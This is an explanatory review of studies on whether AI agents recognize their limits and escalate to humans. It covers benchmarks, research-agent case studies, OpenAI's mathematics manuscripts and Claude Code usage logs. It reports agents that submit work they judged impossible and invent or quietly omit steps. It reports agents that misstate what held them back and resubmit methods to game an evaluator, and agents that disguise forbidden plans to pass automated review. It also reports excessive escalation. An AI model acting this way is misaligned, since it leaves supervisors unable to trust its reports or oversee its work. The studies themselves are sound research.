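Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 records of failed attempts by why the agents failed. The two GPT models mostly didn't recognize that anything was missing. On database tasks, about three quarters or more of their reasoning failures came from a wrong belief that they applied consistently. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the notes available to it said the column did not exist in the production database. Giving such a model a way to ask makes little difference, because it doesn't recognize that it needs to.

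Claude Opus 4.6 explored a lot, using two to five times as many tokens as the other models, and sometimes concluded that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway. Gemini asked many questions about databases, but they were often too broad to get a useful reply. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short account of the same work, concludes that one model needs to learn to detect uncertainty, another to act on it, and a third to ask precise questions.

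The evidence for such distinct characters is weaker than this suggests. The account reports that Claude recognized it was stuck and submitted anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures", a category for agents that pursue the wrong goal, invent something or knowingly submit bad work. That is 9 of 20 records, all from runs in which Claude had no human to ask. When it could ask, the share was 40%, compared with 35% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 31% for Gemini and 29% for GPT-5.4-Pro. With so few records, these differences could easily be due to chance. Claude was, however, the only model to write explicitly that a task was infeasible, though it did so only on database tasks.

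The records still show that an agent can notice a problem without acting on it. Claude never escalated, but a supervisor who read its reasoning would have found the problem described there.

Agents asked for help even less often in an experiment closer to research. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), agents wrote input files for GEOS, a scientific simulator. The researchers left out more and more of the specification and gave the agents a tool for consulting a supervisor, played by another language model that had the full specification. In 31 of 32 runs, the agent never used the tool. Instead, it read between 142 and 404 example files and copied values from similar problems.

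The researchers conclude that an agent's decision to ask depends on whether it has another place to look for the answer. This is sensible when the examples contain the answer. HiL-Bench excludes such cases by design, but they are common in research, where there is nearly always a published value from a somewhat similar experiment. An agent that treats such a value as good enough will rarely ask for help, and its supervisor may never learn that the value came from a different experiment.

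### Requests beyond an agent's tools

An agent may also have to admit that it can't do something at all. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested this with a simulated voice assistant for cars, which had 58 tools for navigation, climate control, email and so on, and 19 rules to follow. In 90 tasks, the researchers removed a tool, one of a tool's settings or part of its output, so that the assistant could not fulfil the request. To pass, it had to tell the user about this limit without breaking a rule or making an invalid tool call. They ran every task three times.

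| | Ordinary requests, average success | Impossible requests, average success | Impossible requests, success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 60% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 43% | 27% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was better than GPT-5 at ordinary requests but clearly worse at impossible ones. Doing a task well and admitting that one can't do it are evidently different skills, though the weakest models in the table were poor at both. The models were also inconsistent. GPT-5 handled 82% of the impossible requests correctly in at least one of three runs but only 60% in all three, so for about a fifth of these requests it admitted its limits in some runs but not in others.

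In a selection of failures that Kirmayr and colleagues read, GPT-4.1 had invented a success in about 40% of its cases, for example by reporting an action for which it had no tool. GPT-5 did this less often. Its usual fault, in about 70% of its failures, was to leave out a secondary step without mentioning it. For example, the rules require a weather check before the assistant opens the sunroof, but if the check was impossible, GPT-5 might open the roof without saying that it hadn't checked. This fault is more worrying for a research supervisor than outright invention, because an agent that can't run a control experiment but reports the main result as usual gives her little reason to look closer.

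Kirmayr and colleagues attribute these failures to training that rewards a plausible completion more than an open admission of failure, though their experiment doesn't test this explanation. If they are right, the failures are another form of the hoarding problem in law firms.

The scores are somewhat noisy because a language model plays the user. In 450 runs of GPT-5 on the impossible requests, the researchers found 22 errors by the simulated user, which were the only reason GPT-5's record was inconsistent on 8 of the 90 tasks. The tasks don't count as problems of competence under the rough test, because a much stronger model with the same tools would be stuck too. A missing tool is also easier to spot than a missing ability, because the agent has a list of its tools.

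### Asking too much

Another 50 tasks in CAR-bench contain an ambiguity that the assistant should resolve either by asking the user or by looking up information it already has access to, such as the user's saved preferences. Asking when it could have looked up the answer counts as a failure. GPT-5 succeeded in all three runs on only 36% of these tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 46%. GPT-5 mostly acted too early, either guessing or asking the user before it had checked the available information.

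*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports a more extreme case of excessive deference, in which models' decisions to ask for help depended little on how much it could improve their score. Seven language models could answer a question alone, for a score of 0 or 1, or give up points to consult an expert. At the largest deduction, even a correct expert answer left a model with at most −0.5 points, so asking was always worse than guessing at random. The models still asked in 21% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. When there was no deduction, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% hardly increased how often they asked, and four small models asked slightly less.

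The setting is artificial, and a model may simply have learnt that consulting experts is polite. But the result is a reason not to treat a high rate of questions as a sign of good judgment, since the same agent might ask just as often about problems it can solve.

Asking more questions also doesn't help much by itself. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. It required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one clarifying question in each of 296 cases, up from the 38% of cases in which Astra had previously asked. The average number of steps rose from 28 to 38, and the completion score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference well within the margin of error. Astra's own decisions about when to ask were apparently no worse than asking every time, and they took fewer steps.

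Completion scores can also penalize an agent for stopping at the right moment. In one PersonaCUABench task, a user who was careful about money wanted a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prepared a draft for $1,800 and reported that it had sent nothing. The original grading program gave it zero because the offer was unfinished. Training agents on such scores would teach them to send the offer.

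### Thresholds that differ from model to model

The experiments so far record whether agents ask, but don't separate how confident an agent is from how confident it must be before it acts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (March 2026) separated the two by telling the model how accurate it could expect to be. They used records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, with moral dilemmas for self-driving cars as an extra check. They might tell the model, for instance, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then predicted the human decision, saw its own prediction, and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

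The researchers varied the supplied accuracy and plotted how often each of eight models escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to each model's results and defined its *implicit threshold* as the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. The last column of this table applies the cost rule to their figures to show how bad an error would have to be, relative to an escalation, for that threshold to be the best one.

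| | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most decisions even if it were certain to be right. No way of weighing errors against escalations justifies that. The other thresholds are not wrong in themselves, because the researchers had not told the models how to weigh the two. But a user would have no reason to expect the thresholds to differ so much. Someone who replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts on predictions it is barely more likely than not to get right. Model size doesn't predict caution either, since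 the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model was less cautious.

Both extremes can lead to large losses. If an error is ten times as bad as an escalation, an agent with a threshold of 53% keeps decisions it gets right 60% of the time. The average loss on each of these decisions equals that of four escalations. If an error is only twice as bad as an escalation, an agent that escalates decisions it would get right 95% of the time incurs ten times the average loss of keeping them.

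The thresholds are rough summaries. Several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as their supplied accuracy rose, and on the moral dilemmas the supplied accuracy had almost no effect. All six models tested on the dilemmas escalated at least 68% of them, and Llama 3.3 70B escalated nearly every one. Caution is reasonable on moral dilemmas, but these results suggest that a problem's subject can trigger escalation regardless of the chance of error. A false lemma may not trigger the same caution, because it doesn't sound like a delicate subject.

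DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated how accurate the models believed themselves to be. They measured how often each model escalated without being given an accuracy figure, then found the supplied figure that had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Four of the eight models were overconfident in at least three quarters of conditions, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were more often underconfident. The models' average believed accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini would have escalated too many loans and too few comments. Because these errors offset each other, a supervisor who looked only at its total number of escalations could have missed both.

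These are one-step predictions of what a person would decide, so they measure a model's willingness to escalate more than its ability to recognize a hard problem. A research agent would rarely receive a reliable estimate of its chance of being right. The differences in willingness could still carry over to research, and a supervisor can measure them with tasks whose difficulty she knows.

### Handing hard tasks to a stronger model

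In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (August 2026), Shaikh tested handovers triggered by task difficulty. A junior model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% of 257 short Python problems, and a senior model with 7 billion solved 80.9% of them. As the junior wrote each program, a statistical model estimated its chance of success from its confidence in each next word, and handed the task to the senior if the estimate fell below a threshold. The junior never asked for help itself, so the experiment measures how well a developer can detect trouble from outside the model.

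Shaikh published three predictions before running the test, including that the estimates would separate successes from failures better as the junior wrote more. They did, with the AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.76, although not perfectly steadily.

Another prediction was that handing over early would beat two standard methods with the same amount of computing. Shaikh compared it with one of them, which lets the junior finish and then escalates its least confident answers. Early handovers reached 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens, because the junior didn't finish programs that were going to fail. Counting tokens understates the computing both methods use, since a token from the senior takes nearly five times as much as one from the junior. Shaikh didn't test the other standard method, which picks a model before any work starts, so this prediction is only partly confirmed. The third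 prediction, that the advantage would shrink as the estimates became less well calibrated, hasn't been tested on real models.

At one setting, the system escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7% of all tasks. Escalating the same share at random would have solved about 69%, and escalating exactly the tasks that the junior model was going to fail would have solved about 83%. The signal therefore achieved about 40% of the possible improvement over random escalation. No method could have solved more than about 83%, because both models failed on the remaining tasks.

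Confident errors are a large part of the problem. For a stretch in the middle of the programs, the junior was about as confident in its next words in failed attempts as in successful ones, and briefly more confident. Such errors also explain why the escalation rate fell in Shaikh's simulation. Failures made to look like successes made up 12% of all tasks, and the system kept most of them instead of escalating.

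Writing a few lines of Python with a small model is much simpler than a research agent's work, and many commercial models don't provide the word probabilities that this method needs. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies longer work by agents that can consult a stronger model, but a trained controller again decides when they do. Research supervisors most need agents to choose well when to hand over a fully stated problem because it is too hard. Apart from the one-step predictions of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju and the question-answering test with a paid expert, none of these experiments lets an agent make that choice itself.

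### Does confidence govern the choice?

Barkan and colleagues found that almost all their models' decisions to accept or decline a contract were consistent with the chances of success the models had stated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that a model's belief in its own accuracy and its escalation threshold are "largely independent". If both findings are right, it may seem odd that confidence governs choices in the first experiment but has so little effect on them in the second.

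Much of the conflict arises because the two studies make different comparisons. Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model accepted the tasks it was confident about and declined the rest. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether more confident models were more likely to act than less confident ones. Suppose one model believes it is right 90% of the time on average and acts only when its confidence is above 95%, while another believes it is right 70% of the time and acts above 60%. Both base their decisions entirely on their confidence, but the more confident model escalates more. Mixtral 8x7B is a real example, with the highest estimate of its own accuracy and a threshold over 100%. All eight models escalated less, on the whole, when the accuracy figure they were given was higher, which agrees with Barkan and colleagues.

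"Largely independent" is also a strong conclusion to draw from eight models, because with so few, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. The models' beliefs are inferred, on the assumption that a model responds to its own uncertainty just as it does to a figure supplied from outside. If a model escalates most decisions anyway, a small change in its escalation rate can produce a large change in its inferred confidence.

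The contract decisions fitted a threshold much more neatly than the escalations did. The design of the tasks is a more likely explanation than the choice of models, because Llama models took part in both studies, and they followed their stated estimates in the contract study but escalated nearly everything in the other. Barkan and colleagues named the stakes, a dollar either way, and had each model write its estimate and its decision in the same reply. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju at first named no stakes and never asked for an estimate. When they told the models that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini made the best choice 76% of the time, up from 65%, but Qwen3.5-9B improved by only two points. Naming the stakes therefore explains at most part of the difference.

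Having to write the estimate down next to the decision may matter more. Claude's behavior on HiL-Bench fits this: it concluded that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway, and nobody had asked it for a probability. A direct test would have the same agents choose whether to escalate the same problems, with and without first stating their chances of success. If stating them makes agents act on their doubts, a supervisor could get the benefit by adding a line to her instructions, though the agents would be acting on estimates that are usually too high.

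## Tests and case studies of agents doing research

A coding agent can usually run tests before it decides whether to submit its work or ask for help. A research agent often has no tests to run, and the person who set the question may not know the answer either (the low q of the cost formulas). This makes it harder for the agent to notice that a problem is too hard for it, and harder for anyone else to catch its failure to notice.

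### Why research is harder to judge than code

Without tests, researchers mostly rely on each other's opinion of the work, which is slow to arrive and not very consistent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe how NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An agent could learn something from such decisions about which of its papers were good, but each decision would take months, and many would depend on who reviewed the paper.

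The question an agent is given may be ill-posed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom mention a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that depends on the definition of "density", which has several. An automated prover disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. The website that tracks Erdős's problems lists this one as solved. Whether the prover answered his question is a matter of interpretation, and a more capable prover would face the same difficulty.

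A research question may also have no positive answer. In most coding benchmarks, somebody has already fixed the bug, so an agent that can't fix it has failed. When a research agent finds nothing, it may have searched badly or there may be nothing to find. Suppose half the questions in a set have a positive answer. If an agent finds the answer 90% of the time when there is one, a failed search leaves a 9% chance that it missed something. If it finds the answer only 20% of the time, that chance is 44%, only slightly below the 50% chance of a positive answer before the search. So an agent can't judge how strongly its null result suggests that there is nothing to find unless it has a fair idea of its own competence.

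Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that agents could produce research that looks compelling but contains critical errors that both the agents and people miss, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. This is worse than failing to find a solution and knowing it, because everyone is then confident in something false. The agents wouldn't escalate the problem, and their supervisor couldn't find it by checking.

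### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted open-ended tasks that could still be graded. They approached the researchers who wrote two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, gave an agent the central question of each paper, and had the researchers review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far developers can control them. The other task was to build a detector for a type of model that makes predictions from tables, to warn users when new data differ too much from the data the model was built on.

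The agent in both cases was Claude Opus 4.8. For each question it had full web access, graphics processors for experiments, $3,000 to spend on model use and, in the end, six days. It could send its paper for review to a subagent that saw only the finished document. It also had instructions to consult three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents did the engineering almost entirely on their own, including large literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to machines that kept crashing. The authors still rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence and prose they found very hard to read.

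Neither agent claimed to have succeeded. At the original five-day deadline, each submitted a draft, reported that its own reviewer had rated the draft a "Weak Reject", and listed what it would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues searched the records and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents invented or misstated results five times, and the main agent caught all five. When a test on a second model seemed to overturn the detector paper's negative finding, which would have made for a more exciting paper, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Many of Kirgis's collaborators had expected less honesty. Before the runs, 4 of 11 predicted that the agent would misreport an experiment, and 7 of 11 predicted that it would cherry-pick results.

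These reports were good compared with the false proof that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro submitted in First Proof. A supervisor who read them would not have thought either paper was finished. They worked much less well as escalations, for reasons mostly unrelated to honesty.

The detector agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Advice from someone who knew the field would have helped most at that point. The agent instead committed to a paper about a negative result and put it through ten rounds of review and revision, each of which ended in a "Weak Reject". The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

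The agents also seem to have misjudged what was holding them back. Their reports listed what they could do with more time, although neither agent had spent half of its model budget. Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours. The personas agent spent nine hours of it testing a new method, which failed, and the detector agent's final draft got another "Weak Reject". Kirgis and colleagues think that still more time would only have produced longer papers with the same defects. If they are right, the agents lacked the judgment to choose better experiments but reported a shortage of time, which could have led a supervisor to keep granting extensions.

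The detector paper also argued that no such detector could exist, after the agent had failed to build one. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The agent's own reviewer had already objected that a null result on six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work. The agent mostly answered such criticism by narrowing its claims and adding caveats.

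In research, a negative finding is a respectable result, so an agent can turn "I could not do it" into "it cannot be done" without inventing any data. A coding agent can't do this, because it can't pass the tests by claiming that a bug has no fix. A research agent that makes this claim has failed to escalate the problem. The failure is harder to spot than a false proof because every experiment in the paper is real.

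Kirgis and colleagues required each agent to produce a paper and offered no option to abstain, which they acknowledge may have pushed the detector agent towards a negative result. First Proof's prompt had the same flaw. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and this agent also reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

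The self-reviews rejected every draft, and the authors agreed, but this doesn't show that self-reviews would make a good trigger for escalation. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. Testing whether the self-reviews can tell good papers from bad ones would require some good papers too. The self-reviews were also milder than the authors' verdicts. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited those recommendations as important context in their final reports, even though the other reviews were far more critical.

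Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written what they were reviewing, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These limitations don't make the rejections look wrong, because the agents' own reviewer made many of the same criticisms. The results leave open how newer models would do and how often agents would stop early if told that they could.

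### Research with a measurable target

The same model did far better in a study where a program could score its results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train faults out of small open-weight models. The ten faults included deception, flattery of the user and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety rules. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, sent the trained model to a separate evaluator and read the score before trying again.

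For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the evaluator combined the scores on them with a geometric mean. A method that halved the gap on three benchmarks but closed none of it on a fourth therefore scored zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

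The agents improved the models on all ten faults, and the gains held up on another benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers got one try each, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck.

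This study doesn't record escalation, and the agents had little opportunity to escalate. They described each method in a short paper before they saw any results, and the evaluator then judged the method. Nobody asked the agents whether they had succeeded. They didn't decide when a problem was too hard, since a run ended when time ran out or the scores stopped rising. The results fit the earlier calculation that self-knowledge matters little when checks are cheap. The supervisor would lose very little even if most of the 150 methods failed, because she only needs the best one and an agent costs about $4 an hour.

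The records of cheating are more relevant to whether agents recognize and report their limits. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the full record of all 1,601 methods, and it confirmed cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). This is a minimum, because the monitor may have missed cases. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". It apparently knew that it had nothing better to offer and could have reported this, but the set-up rewarded only a higher score, so it submitted the method again. In other cases agents built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get past the automated review. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report as their best came from cheating.

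The contrast with Kirgis and colleagues' results is suggestive because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, but the comparison isn't clean. Beating an untrained baseline is easier than writing a paper for a top conference, and Chen's agents had hundreds of tries, while Kirgis's agents had six days for a single paper. Chen and colleagues doubt that their results extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also note that some alignment failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, so somebody has to work out what to measure before the agents can start.

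### Open problems with a proof checker

Mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check an answer nobody knew before. Adamczewski and Bloom used this in FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. An agent had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

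GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the other attempts ran out of budget without a verified proof. Out of 340 attempts, then, two produced a result that counted and no false proof got through. (Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but at a cost of $405, which was over the limit.)

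This record is very different from First Proof's, but it doesn't show that the agents knew their limits. They had Lean on their own machines and could see whether a proof compiled, so they didn't have to judge it themselves. The set-up kept each agent working until it had a verified proof or no money left. An agent that had concluded after an hour that the sunflower conjecture was beyond it had no way to hand the problem back. The results count verified proofs and exhausted budgets, not how often an agent wrongly believed it had an argument.

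Foreseeing which attempts would fail would have saved a lot of money. Astra's two solutions cost $465 together, while its 66 other attempts would come to $19,800 at $300 each. But later attempts by the same model, with larger budgets and various set-ups, show that even an agent with excellent judgment could not have sorted the problems perfectly in advance. This table covers all of Astra's attempts, including the benchmark run.

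| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problems 74 and 126 were clearly within Astra's competence. Problems 548 and 571 were at the edge of it, and an honest estimate of its chances beforehand might have been one in three. Adamczewski and Bloom made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

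It's also doubtful that an agent should escalate in this setting. Lean catches incorrect proofs, so errors do almost no harm, and under the cost rule the agent should keep every problem. The supervisor probably can't prove the sunflower conjecture either. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, which they think may be modest for an important open problem. With a reliable checker and cheap computing, it can be sensible to let agents keep trying, even if each failed attempt costs $300.

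Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by the end of October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model. A stronger model could therefore solve a good share of the problems that no tested agent could solve in August, two months earlier, so a supervisor with access to such a model might do better to escalate to it than to a person.

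### Questions that have no answer

FrontierMath Erdős also contains something close to a test with false premises, because some of its conjectures are untrue. Three of the 68 state that the smallest number of colours needed for a certain colouring of the plane is exactly five, six and seven respectively, so at least two of them are false. An agent earns full credit for disproving a conjecture, and Astra disproved two of the five that it solved across all its attempts. For problem 74, it proved that a certain kind of graph doesn't exist, although Erdős and his co-authors, who had posed the question, suspected that it does.

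Astra and the agent that argued that its detector could not exist both looked for something, didn't find it and concluded that it wasn't there. Astra had to prove the negative in Lean, as rigorously as it would have had to prove the positive, while the detector agent based its conclusion on only six failed attempts. An agent that is allowed to reject the premise can evidently do so for good reasons, but it is hard to tell whether its reasons are good without a checker.

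Most tests don't give credit for a correct negative answer. Epoch AI's other collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, requires each answer to be a concrete object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that a program can check. Adamczewski and Bloom cite its makers' estimate that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution. The program can't confirm that no such object exists, so an agent that correctly recognized an impossible problem would score the same as one that made no progress.

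### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the usual evidence about AI in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The largest of these announcements came in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant enough.

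The manuscripts claim full or partial solutions, and some of the claims were false. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The model had written up a broken argument as finished and then built on it, so a single failure to escalate affected three manuscripts.

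Seventeen faulty manuscripts out of 722 would be a very good record if those were all the errors, but nobody could have known that after a day. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the ones without a formal check. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, which would not have compiled if a sign error had broken the argument. For the rest, readers have only the model's text.

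Reading the rest will take a lot of work. In the second round of First Proof, two or three referees read each of 39 submissions. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need between 1,400 and 2,200 reviews. The average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. If a referee needs an eight-hour day for each manuscript, checking takes almost three times as long as production, so a supervisor who reads everything can't keep up with even one agent. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

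The model's failures would reveal more about escalation than the 722 manuscripts do. OpenAI says the model failed on thousands of other problems, and Sutherland has asked the company to publish those too. The list would show which problems were too hard. The model's answers to them would be even more useful, because it may have reported failure on nearly all of them, or it may have produced thousands of false proofs that OpenAI filtered out before the release. The manuscripts don't show which happened, and a mathematician deciding how far to trust the unchecked ones would treat them very differently if she knew.

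The release does offer a flag that doesn't depend on the model's judgment, which is whether a result has a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have separated the finished work from the work that needs a person, much as a good escalation policy does.

The flag can be wrong in both directions. A correct argument may lack a Lean proof because formalizing it is too much work. Epoch AI cites an earlier OpenAI result on distances between points. Its proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized. An agent that ran out of money halfway through such a job would look as if it had failed at the mathematics.

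A correct proof can also come with a false claim about its importance. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and at first stated that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can't detect this, because an uncredited idea doesn't make a proof wrong. Specialists needed several days with a paper of nearly 250 pages to find the problem.

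## Records of agents in use

Logs of ordinary use cover far more work than tests and case studies do, and they record how often agents stop and how often people step in. Only a request from the agent counts as an escalation. When a person corrects a mistake unasked, the agent has not escalated, and it may have missed a good reason to do so.

### Stops and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that, in a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both became more common as tasks got more complex, but the agent's questions increased faster. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude rated the complexity, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions to check its ratings.

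Anthropic suggests that Claude therefore has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The doubling of questions on complex tasks is weak evidence of good judgment. Complex tasks involve more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random moments would ask more often during them. Failures may also increase faster than questions. If an agent asks for help on 5% of simple tasks and 10% of complex ones, but fails 2% of the simple tasks and 40% of the complex ones, it asks twice as often on complex tasks but seeks help on at most a quarter of those it fails.

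Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn is the work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic attributes the change to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step, but says they may also set harder tasks.

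The reasons for interrupting give a rough idea of what the agent failed to ask about. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Others stopped the agent because it was slow or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help (7%). Only the first group is likely to contain many missed escalations. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns, which doesn't include problems they didn't notice.

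Most of this work is much smaller than a research project. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. By comparison, Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked for six days.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies run on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. People seem to supervise less closely where an agent is more likely to need help, perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise, and that users may be slower to give up step-by-step approval in fields where checking a result takes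 as much expertise as producing it. Checking research often takes that much expertise when there is no proof checker.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions. People mostly decided what to do, and Claude mostly decided how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject, which suggests that experts can hand over larger pieces of work.

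### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in AI research involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, and an automated classifier judged whether each task succeeded.

OpenAI doesn't say who started the interventions, so the figure may combine questions from agents with corrections from researchers who were watching. The figure also covers only successful tasks, whereas missed escalations would be among the failures, or among the successes if the classifier overlooked the error. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well include those where it was hardest to tell whether the agent should have asked.

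The figure does show that agents often needed people even when the work succeeded. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This ratio is a crude measure of how many agents each person directs, and it is far below the 50 agents in the earlier illustration. Escalations may not be the limit, since researchers do much besides directing agents. Use also varied widely, with the median researcher using more than $600 worth of computing a day and the top tenth using more than $7,000.

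OpenAI's researchers have also been asking one another fewer questions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help have declined, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. Garicano's theory predicts that people will ask for help less when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. But posts would also decline if researchers accepted wrong answers from agents on matters they used to take to an expert.

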